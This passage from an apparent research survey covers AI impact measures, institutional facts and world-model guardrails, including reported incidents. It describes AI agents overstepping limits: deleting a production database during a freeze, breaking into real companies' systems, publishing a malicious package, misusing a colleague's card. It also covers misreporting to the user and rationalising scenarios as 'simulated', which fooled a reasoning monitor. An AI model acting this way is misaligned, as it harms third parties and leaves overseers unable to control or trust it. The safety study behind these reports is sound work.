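A designer's description may also turn out to be wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. This causes an ontological crisis, in which the agent's goal no longer has an obvious meaning and the agent can't plan until it finds one.

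De Blanc proposes translating between the two descriptions. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc looks for the translation under which each model best predicts what the other would predict, both for movements and for what the agent sees. A computer search matched each end with the same end in the old model, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It matched the middle place with the old second or third, with a probability of about one half each. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

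A commenter on TurnTrout's essay made much the same argument about world states, that words like "cat" and "vase" keep their meaning when physics changes because people translate them. The corridor shows that such translation can work, but de Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. People also adjust their concepts to suit their purposes. Another commenter gives the example of land ownership, which once extended upwards without limit. When aircraft arrived, people changed the concept so that not every flight was a trespass.

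TurnTrout thinks such crises count against theories of impact based on a fixed description. He reports that during one of his own he was unsure what was a big deal, and that his sense of this returned to normal afterwards. He argues that if impact depended only on physical facts, his doubts should have made no difference. His own theory needs only a description that can express what the person cares about, but that description can't treat everything as a single state.

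Naiff and Goel warn that an agent's idea of low impact may drift away from people's as it learns more. Similarly, a believer who loses their faith comes to see private blasphemy as trivial rather than grave. An agent may also have a reason to corrupt its own model, since it could reduce its penalty by believing that its actions change nothing.

The measures differ in how much of a description someone must supply:

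| Measure | What someone must supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of features | The features and a scale for each | Trivial readings outweigh important ones |
| Relative reachability | The set of states | Every distinguishable state counts equally |
| AUP with random goals | The set of states | Irrelevant detail drowns out real losses |
| AUP with a learned goal | Observations and a way to compress them | The compression omits something important |
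| People's attainable utility | Their aims and concepts | The agent manages their beliefs |

Random goals are more sensitive to the description than the gridworld results suggest. If the room also has ten light switches that the robot can flip at will, the number of states rises from 18 to 18,432, and breaking the vase lowers the value of the average random goal by about 0.005% instead of 5%. This is because 9,216 states remain, and another one nearly always satisfies a random goal almost perfectly. SafeLife avoided this by learning a compressed description, and the compression mattered. When the researchers replaced the learned description with a random combination of what was on the screen, side effects fell only slightly in three of the four tasks.

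So AUP still requires choosing features. Instead of a list of billions, it requires a decision about which differences between states to record. MuZero's training shows that a model built for one task may not record the vase.

### Measuring people's power

AUP can also miss harm to other people, because it measures changes in the agent's own abilities. If a robot locks a tenant out of her flat but keeps its own key, its ability to pursue its auxiliary goals may hardly change. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent that must not increase its own abilities builds a second agent without that restriction or persuades a person to act for it. The billions-of-features measure doesn't have this weakness, because it counts changes in the readings no matter who causes them.

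Some recent work therefore measures what people can do. Earlier researchers had used "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of how much control a person's actions give them over future states. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces it with a measure of how well people can attain a wide range of possible goals. This measure depends on what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do. If the tenant doesn't know that the robot would open a door when asked, the door may add nothing to her power.

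This approach tries to avoid the problem of meaning by counting any condition that a human might want. The AI mainly needs to know what people can do and what results, so a good model of transition probabilities provides most of what the calculation requires. The AI still has to identify the people, their available actions and their expectations.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations by aggregating power fairly across people and over time. An aggregate is necessary because one person's power often limits another's. For example, a landlord's power to change the locks gives him more options but leaves his tenants with fewer. The paper derives its objective from axioms, as in social choice theory, and argues that an agent pursuing it would accept correction, follow norms and keep commitments without separate rules. The axioms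 have to define a fair distribution of power, so this version openly depends on a value judgement.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) stays closer to AUP. It allows arbitrary scoring functions in place of the auxiliary goals and adjusts λ while the system runs, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This removes much of the guesswork from choosing λ. But someone or something must recognise undesirable outcomes when they happen, and a low long-run rate still allows occasional failures, any of which could be irreversible.

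Counting every possible goal can hide a loss that matters to the Pebblehoarders. If they can move and stack obsidian blocks in as many ways as they could pebbles, they can bring about just as many conditions as before. A measure that weighted all those conditions equally would show no loss of power when the Pebblehoarders lost everything they cared about.

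## A deleted database and a real target: facts that depend on people

A company's server holds two byte-for-byte identical files. One is a forgotten copy, and the other is under a legal hold, an instruction from the company's lawyers to keep anything that may matter in a lawsuit. Deleting either file changes the disk in the same way, but deleting the held one may destroy evidence. As with the Pebblehoarders' obsidian, the physical change doesn't reveal this difference.

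The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed facts of this kind in *On Brute Facts* (1958). A grocer delivers potatoes that a customer ordered. In a society that buys and sells, the delivery amounts to the customer owing him money, but it doesn't guarantee the debt, because the scene might be part of an amateur film. John Searle later called facts like the debt institutional and gave them the general form "X counts as Y in context C". A printed piece of paper counts as money in the United States. Deleting a file counts as tidying up in one context and as destroying evidence in another. Institutional facts hold only because people accept them, unlike brute facts such as the size of a file.

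Adding the hold to the state is not enough to make relative reachability penalise deleting the held file more than deleting another file. Two files that the agent can delete but not restore work like the two breakable vases, so deleting either one brings a penalty of 0.5. If the state also records whether the first file is under a hold, which the agent cannot change, there are eight states instead of four. Deleting either file still removes access to two states, so the penalty is 0.25 for both. The held file matters more only if someone gives its loss more weight, or if the model predicts what people will do about it, such as a judge penalising the company.

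An agent that deletes the held file may not have known about the hold. It may also have misunderstood the hold, for example by assuming that it covered only emails, or it may have known that the file was protected and deleted it anyway. Only the first is an omission from the world model, and adding facts won't stop an agent that disregards them. One way to find out which happened is to tell the agent about the hold, run it again and see whether it behaves differently.

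### The Replit database

Replit is a software company whose AI agent writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which reproduces a Fast Company article, reports that after nine days of work he told the agent to "freeze" the code, meaning to leave it unchanged for a while, and came back to find that it had erased the database. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025).

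Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. The agent also wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

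Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze, and the agent later said it had disregarded it. But this account is poor evidence. The agent wrote it in reply to an accusing question, and "panicked" is what a person might say in that position. Lemkin had complained the day before, in posts quoted by TechTarget, that the same agent was inventing data and reports. The screenshots don't show how the agent understood the situation when it deleted the data. The freeze may have dropped out of the text it was working from. Or the agent may have read "freeze the code" as leaving the data open to change, or mistaken the live database for a test copy.

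Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. NDTV quotes him promising a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened. He also announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases, the live ones that people rely on. This turns an institutional boundary into a physical one, because an agent working on a test version cannot reach the live data whatever it thinks it may do. The protection therefore doesn't require the agent to understand a freeze any better. SaaStr similarly called for controls that an agent cannot bypass and recovery procedures that don't depend on what the agent knows about the system.

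The false claim about the rollback is a simpler kind of error, because whether Replit can restore a database is a technical fact. That fact determines whether a deletion is a nuisance or a disaster, so an agent that gets it wrong would misjudge the impact even if it fully understood the freeze.

### A fictional company with a real name

There is much more evidence about the second case. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. The prompts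 also did not limit where the model could look.

In Searle's terms, whether a break-in counts as solving the exercise or as attacking a stranger depends on the context. The models had to work out which context they were in, and one of the few facts they had been given about it was false.

In July, Anthropic blamed this false information and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. It revised that diagnosis on 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company regrets making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. For the new assessment, its researchers paused the recorded runs to question the models. They also edited the records and let the models continue from there. By then, they had found a fourth incident, from January.

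Claude Opus 4.7 tried about 1,800 actions on its intended target without success, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account. When the researchers paused the run and asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It raised the question of ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

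The researchers then added different pieces of information to the record:

| Information added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of them only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behaviour, because it had already accepted that. Evidence about permission changed its behaviour a great deal, which suggests that it had misjudged the permission rather than disregarded it. The permission was arguably also missing, since the prompt did not define it. Still, Opus 4.7 could have reached the right answer from the information it had, because when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered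 a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it did not. The question was leading, though, and Anthropic found that wording affected the models' answers.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public Python software registry in an attempt to get the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one of them to get into a security firm's database. Before publishing it, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

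To see whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 clearly described only 1% that way in the original run. This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access. In a more telling experiment, the researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed itself to publishing the package. When they gave it stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without that evidence.

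So a missing fact doesn't adequately explain Mythos 5's behavior, and at least part of the fault was disregard. Telling it plainly that it had reached the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

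An internal research model lost contact with its target machine when the test environment shut that machine down. The model considered at length whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that this internet was a complete replica, and mistook other organisations' machines for targets meant for other contestants. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism, but when the researchers later reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it always backed off. This suggests that the model misjudged the situation and was biased towards the answer that let it continue.

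This model lacked permission to give up. When the researchers told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. The model in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to stop eight times, but the stop command didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine and never questioned whether it was allowed to. Anthropic has studied the January run less closely.

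The evidence comes from the company that made the models. The company used language models to classify most of the answers, and its reruns start from records that already contain misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

### Worden's argument for a model of the social world

In *AI and World Models* (2026), Robert Worden of the Active Inference Institute sets out requirements for a model that could check an AI's actions and veto harmful ones. He starts with the usual idea of a world model, quoting a Google AI summary about physics and 3D environments. He objects that AI systems already affect people and institutions as much as objects. A checker that predicts only physical effects would miss the effects on people and institutions, so its model must also cover the social world and people's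 states of mind.

A minor incident illustrates his point. In July 2026, someone at Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out example tasks on random web pages. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Claude submitted an invented tip on a police page about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody wasted time on it. Physically, Claude had only typed a few sentences into a form, so a model of physics would have given no reason to veto the action.

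Worden admits that a social model would predict poorly. Theories of society have fuzzy limits and are seldom said to predict what people will do, whereas a good physical theory has clear limits, explains a lot of data with few assumptions, and usually predicts what will happen. He considers modelling the social world a daunting research problem, but suggests that a checker could work with wide ranges of probability and so be more cautious. For example, if it blocked any action with more than a 2% chance of serious harm, it would allow an action for which a reliable physical theory put the chance at 1%. But if two equally plausible theories of how customers will react put the chance at 0.5% and 9.5%, the average would be 5% and the checker would block the action.

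This admission matters less for institutional facts than for social prediction in general. An agent can look up or ask whether a freeze is in force, or whether the lawyers want a file kept, without forecasting how Lemkin or a judge will behave. The checker does need to forecast behaviour when it has to estimate how much harm a violation would do.

Worden also requires a common ground, which linguists define as the understanding that people in a conversation share and know that they share. It contains facts about the surroundings, such as that there is a fire, and facts about minds, such as that each person knows about the fire and knows that the other does too. People use it to work out what words refer to. If one person says "he will come" and only Fred is in sight, both understand that "he" is Fred. If the other replies "we will set off then", both understand that "then" means when Fred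 arrives.

Both incidents involved words of this kind. Lemkin's "freeze" protected the data only if he and the agent agreed on what it covered, and he could safely leave the project only if the agent knew that he was relying on it. Opus 4.7 had to decide what a company's name referred to. The people who wrote the exercise meant a fictional company on their own machines and didn't know that Opus 4.7 could reach a real one. Opus 4.7 searched for anything that belonged to the named company and settled on the real one.

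A checker also needs to assess the context independently of the agent. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated and the monitor accepted this too. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

### Whether language models have facts

Worden argues that language models have no common ground, because a common ground consists of facts and language models have only patterns of words. He says they have no world model for the same reason, so he would build both in conventional software and use the language model only to propose words.

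His main argument supports a narrower conclusion, that engineers cannot verify what facts a neural network contains. He says a theory of such a network would be a list of billions of connection strengths, from which nobody could prove anything useful. A network may still contain facts, and the general-agents theorem implies that a sufficiently competent agent must. The theorem doesn't show that today's language models are competent enough.

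Experiments also count against the strong claim. Language models can write working, if flawed, world models, as they did for Djaffal and colleagues. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 ignored a record of the company's age but changed course after a notice about permission, as we would expect if it represented the company as real and the attack as allowed. Worden could answer that the model has only learned that text resembling a prohibition tends to precede text resembling obedience, and behaviour alone can't rule this out.

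Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tools found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. If the tools are right, what the model represented internally differed from what it was writing. But the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic regards these results as weak and inconclusive on their own.

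Worden's claim that language models lack a *stable* common ground holds up better. In a human conversation, he argues, facts stay fixed unless someone has a reason to change them. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since, even though nobody had withdrawn the reminder. A model can evidently use a fact when it is fresh but fail to retain it, and an agent that works for many hours has to retain a fact such as a freeze throughout.

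### Adding ownership and permission to the list

Defenders of fact-based representations can reply that institutional facts are also facts. Someone can record that the second file is under a hold, that held files must not be deleted, and that only the legal department can lift the hold. Companies already keep such records for people. Anthropic thinks its models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. The operator's message that stopped Opus 4.7 every time also simply added a fact.

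Critics answer that the list has no natural end. An instruction to attack a named company counts as permission, unless it means another company with the same name. Even then, the attack is permitted if that company has agreed to take part, unless the employee who agreed had no authority to do so. Anscombe's film is another such exception, and she thought no description could include them all in advance. Dreyfus's question of how a program knows which facts matter arises again for each exception.

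Institutional facts also vary between organizations, and people can change them by agreement. A code freeze at one firm may forbid any change to the data, while another firm exempts urgent repairs. If a lawyer lifts the legal hold on the file over the telephone, nothing on the disk changes, so an agent monitoring the file would not notice, whereas it could see a crack in a vase. A robot might infer that people want a vase kept intact because it has survived in a busy room. The agent could not infer the hold in this way, because an unneeded file also survives if nobody deletes it.

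An entry on the list is therefore only a report of what people have agreed, and it can be out of date or wrong. The statement that there was no internet access was one such entry, and the models should have trusted it less as the evidence against it grew.

The defenders' best answer is that an agent doesn't need to know every exception if it records where each entry came from and who can change it, because it can then ask that person before doing anything serious. Lemkin's instruction to show him all changes first would have worked this way, since he knew what the freeze covered even if the agent didn't. But the instruction would be a weak safeguard on its own, because an agent can disregard it like any other.

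Asking can also make an agent less usable. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on early versions of tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries, such as impossible tasks that reward it for giving up. The second did not, and its training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the boundary training a mistake.

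Its new tests mostly measure whether a model respects a stated boundary. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the stated scope. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model judged that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but believed the people were bots or actors. Since the test was a simulation, these judgements were partly correct, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real situations.

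Inferring a permission or an owner that nobody has mentioned is a different skill. The finding that Opus 4.7 questioned its authority in 1.5% of reruns comes closer to measuring it, but all the reruns derive from a single incident. An agent can also know who owns something and still use it without clear permission. During training, Mythos 5 once had to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, then used it anyway because it believed it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. It was in a sandbox, but the same reasoning on a real website would lead it to spend a real colleague's money. To test directly whether an agent infers unmentioned permissions and owners, evaluators could ask it to free up disk space on a server that holds the two identical files, with the hold mentioned only in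 an email elsewhere on the server. They could then count how often the agent looks for a reason to keep one of the files.

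## Predicting consequences with language models before an agent acts

Before deleting the held file to free up disk space, an agent could use a language model to predict what would happen next. If the model has been given the email about the legal hold, it can predict that the company may lose evidence it needs in court. Several recent safety systems work this way. They give a language model a description of the situation, the proposed action and a set of rules, and the model predicts the action's consequences in words. The agent can then go ahead or revise its plan.

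The language model serves as the world model here. Unlike Reiter's axioms, it doesn't require anyone to write down the effects of each action in advance, because it has learned from text what usually follows an action.

### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is setting up a Python project and tries to change the Python version used by the whole operating system. The project may then run, but package managers and other services that depend on the old version break, and repairing them can mean reinstalling the system. Many guardrails (systems that screen an agent's actions) check only whether an action looks dangerous now, so they would probably allow this one.

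SafePred gives a language model the following information before each action:

- the elements on the current screen and their labels
- the proposed action
- the task and the agent's current plan
- the agent's most recent steps, up to seven in the experiments
- safety rules, which a language model has extracted from written policies

The labels on the screen don't show that other programs depend on the system's Python version, so the language model has to have learned this in training. This could be an argument for fact-based representations, since a short list of facts may be enough for a predictor that has already learned a lot about the world.

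The language model first predicts how the screen will change. It then predicts whether the action will advance the task, create obstacles that may be hard to undo, or lead away from the goal. SafePred prompts the model for this longer-term judgement directly, because simulating many steps one after another is unreliable. Finally, the model lists the rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is above a limit (0.7 in the published examples), SafePred blocks the action. The agent gets an explanation and a suggested alternative, updates its plan, and proposes another action, which SafePred also checks.

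In one example, an agent was formatting a document that contained a planted request to email login credentials to an outside address. When the agent prepared an email to that address, SafePred scored the action 0.8 and blocked it, and the agent returned to formatting. SafePred also gave 0.8 to another agent's repeated clicks on an "Edit bookmark" button, because one of its rules forbids actions that don't advance the task. The score therefore combines harm and lack of progress, which an impact assessment would have to separate.

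In the main experiments, GPT-4o was the agent and Qwen3-Max was the world model. On 100 desktop tasks from the safety test OS-Harm, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which tests resistance to instructions planted on websites, it raised the share from 55% to 98%. The agent also completed more tasks on both tests.

These results provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying a long-term risk, but the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without any guardrail, so SafePred could improve on only three. They acknowledge that existing tests rarely include delayed harm. They also took the safety rules from the papers that introduced the two tests, so SafePred had a better description of the dangers than it might have elsewhere.

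### DreamGuard

A language model that rereads a growing record before every action is slow. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this work with a much smaller network. It addresses harm that builds up over several steps. For example, an agent might find a confidential internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to the folder. Each step looks routine, but together they leak the file.

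DreamGuard uses a language model only to turn the text of each step into 2,560 numbers. A recurrent network makes the predictions, carrying a summary of the past from one step to the next. Like MuZero's hidden state, this summary is an array of numbers that people can't read. Before each action, the network predicts the next summary and estimates the probability that the action will cause harm immediately and the probability that the run is heading towards harm.

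DreamGuard's network first learns to predict what the agent will observe next. It then trains on runs with labels that mark the first harmful step, learning to predict the probability that a run is heading towards harm. The target probability is 1 at that step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier. A model trained only to predict observations might lose details that signal danger. Training on the labels teaches DreamGuard to keep such details, but only for the labelled kinds of harm.

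On SafetyDrift, a test of slowly developing harm, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7% of safe ones. When it intervened before the harm, it acted an average of 3.6 steps ahead. The test was probably small, since all the reported detection and false-alarm rates are multiples of 1/27. On three other tests, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, with false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. Each check took about 25 milliseconds.

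Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on these four tests. It took 7 to 19 seconds per check and caught only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs, far below what its developers reported. The developers designed it for agents that operate a screen, so the change of setting may have hurt its performance.

In one experiment, DreamGuard ran without its summary of the past and judged each action only from the task, the current observation and the action itself. On one test, it caught every unsafe run but raised false alarms in 73.7% of safe runs, up from 9.8%. Part of the increase may come from the alarm thresholds, which were set on a different test. Still, the result suggests that a guardrail needs history to recognise harmless actions as well as dangerous ones.

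### Optional and binding predictions

A guardrail can improve safety even if its predictions are poor, for instance by blocking so much that the agent does very little. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, therefore examined the predictions, and what agents did with them, separately from the final outcome. They compared three ways of using predictions:

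- **None.** The agent acts without a separate world model.
- **Optional.** The agent may ask a world model about an action, then do whatever it likes.
- **Binding.** A guardrail consults the world model before each eligible action and blocks those it judges too risky. The agent must then propose another action, which the guardrail also checks.

By default, the same language model served as both agent and world model. In the first environment, agents carried out digital workflows such as filing a compliance report or publishing a statement. Their safety score, which ranged from 0 to 100, fell when they broke rules about tools, records or disclosing information. A completion score gave credit for finishing all or part of the task.

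| Agent | Safety, none | Safety, optional | Safety, binding | Completion, none | Completion, optional | Completion, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding predictions raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points. GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score rose the most, but its completion score fell by 8.4 points. GPT-5.6-Terra's completion score fell by 4.7 points. A third score, for whether the actions suited the task, rose by 2.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and changed by less than a point for the others.

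Optional predictions had no consistent effect across the agents, but they seemed to make Qwen3.5-27B less safe. Its safety score fell by 3.4 points when it made the predictions itself, by 5.9 when Gemini-3.7-Flash made them, and by 4.8 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash made them. Binding predictions raised its score by 8.3 points when it made them itself, but by only 2.7 with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

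The second environment consisted of simulated household tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task, and the percentage in which it completed the task and the safety checks confirmed that it had done so safely:

| Agent | Completed, none | Completed, optional | Completed, binding | Confirmed safe, none | Confirmed safe, optional | Confirmed safe, binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
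| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly benefited from binding predictions. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success fell with binding predictions when runs with inconclusive safety checks were counted, but rose from 29.4% to 31.6% when those runs were excluded. The share of its actions that failed also rose with binding predictions, from 6.1% to 12.7%.

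Small differences in this table mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the household tasks when doing so was optional, yet its rate of confirmed safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. It received no predictions, so either chance or the mere offer of the tool can evidently move these figures by more than five points.

The effect on token use was much clearer. In the digital workflows, binding checks raised the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per task from about 135,000 to 850,000, a factor of 6.3. In the household tasks, they raised token use by a factor of 3.2.

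When predictions were optional in the digital workflows, agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about 90% of consultations, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the agent.

### Missed risks and distant steps

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven language models on recorded runs in which the rule-breaking actions were already known. The world model was given a run up to a certain point and had to predict whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a rule, and if so, which rule.

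Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure for this purpose because most actions are harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 100 actions are risky. A world model that labels every action safe is 90% accurate. One that identifies two of the risky actions and raises no false alarms is 92% accurate, but its recall, the share of risky actions it identifies, is only 20%. Zhao and colleagues found that models with fairly high accuracy often had low recall, and that models often failed to identify the right rule.

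A method that does better on one of the two measures can do worse on the other. Qwen3.5-27B predicted the sixth action in the workflows more accurately when it simulated the intermediate steps than when it judged that action directly, but it caught fewer of the risks.

Recall also fell for several models when they had to predict beyond the next action, though the decline was not always steady. Predicting further ahead is harder partly because the world model must also predict what the agent will do. Suppose an agent is reading an internal report and will publish a summary two steps later. A world model may contain the rule that publishing names is forbidden, but it can't reliably predict whether the agent will remove them first. If it predicts each next action correctly 90% of the time, it predicts five in a row correctly only 59% of the time.

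The test is somewhat harsh because it compares each prediction with what happened in a single recorded run. A warning about a likely leak counts as a false alarm if the agent removed the names in that run, even though the warning might still have been useful for an impact assessment.

Models given the full rules for a task sometimes caught more risks and named the right rule more often than models given only general safety advice or rules from other tasks.

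### Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text

To test whether agents use the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered it. In one version of the binding guardrail, they replaced each explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders, and removed the risk score and the advice. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion dropped from 82.4 to 71.9.

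They take this as evidence that safety gains don't depend on the agent making proper use of the predictions. But the guardrail kept its original verdict on each action, so it still blocked whatever the world model had rated too risky. The result shows that the veto can protect people even if the agent learns nothing from the explanation, but not that the prediction behind the veto was unnecessary. The drop in completion also suggests that Qwen3.5-27B had been using the explanations, mainly to find a permitted way to finish its task. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, irrelevant text lowered both safety and completion.

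Two other changes affected the verdicts themselves. In one, the researchers reversed every prediction. In the other, they ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the real result. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score:

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
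| Normal predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Real result of the action | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversing the world model's predictions gave the highest safety scores, because the guardrail then blocked the actions that the model considered safe. These were most of the actions, so the agent did almost nothing and broke few rules. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

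Gemini-3.7-Flash was about ten points safer with the real results than with its normal predictions, with no drop in completion. Wrong predictions had therefore probably been making it less safe. The other two agents became no safer. Even a perfect report on one action can leave out its later effects, and it covers only the kinds of harm that someone has written a check for.

### Agents with an exact simulator

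In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) used a world model that couldn't make wrong predictions because it was an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try out an action in the copy without consequences. The agents were nine models that process images and text, and their tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In one condition, the agents didn't know about the copy. In another, they could choose to use it, and in a third, they were instructed to simulate each action first.

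| Model | Used the copy when optional | Success without it | Success, optional | Success, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% of tasks | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |

Agents differed greatly in how often they used the copy, but using it more did not make them more successful. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task and did worse than it did without the copy. In a separate set of questions about images, the world model was a video generator. Seven of the nine models used it for fewer than 10% of the questions, GPT-5 never used it, and access to it hardly changed accuracy.

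The results for forced use look worse than they should because simulated actions counted toward each task's 15-turn limit. When forced to simulate, GPT-5-mini took about 13 turns per task, and nearly 10 of those were simulations. That left fewer than four real actions, compared with about seven when it had no simulator.

The turn limit doesn't explain everything. When Qian and colleagues compared runs with and without the simulator, they found agents that kept simulating and replanning without making progress, misread the simulated results, or lost track of the task. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options. GPT-4o sorted most of these cases. In the 60 cases the researchers examined themselves, its choice of main reason matched theirs 82% of the time. Agents that simulated more often were less successful, but hard tasks may cause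 both repeated simulation and failure.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues are newer, but they too sometimes treated a prediction as reassurance. After a forecast of zero risk, several took the action they had already prepared, without checking anything further.

### Omitted, wrong and unused predictions

An agent with a world model may still delete the held file for three different reasons:

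| Failure | What happens with the held file | Would a richer representation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The world model has no information about the hold, so it predicts only that disk space will be freed | Yes, if it includes the hold and the rule about held files |
| Wrong | The world model knows about the hold but predicts that a backup will preserve the file, when no backup exists | Only if the mistake comes from missing information |
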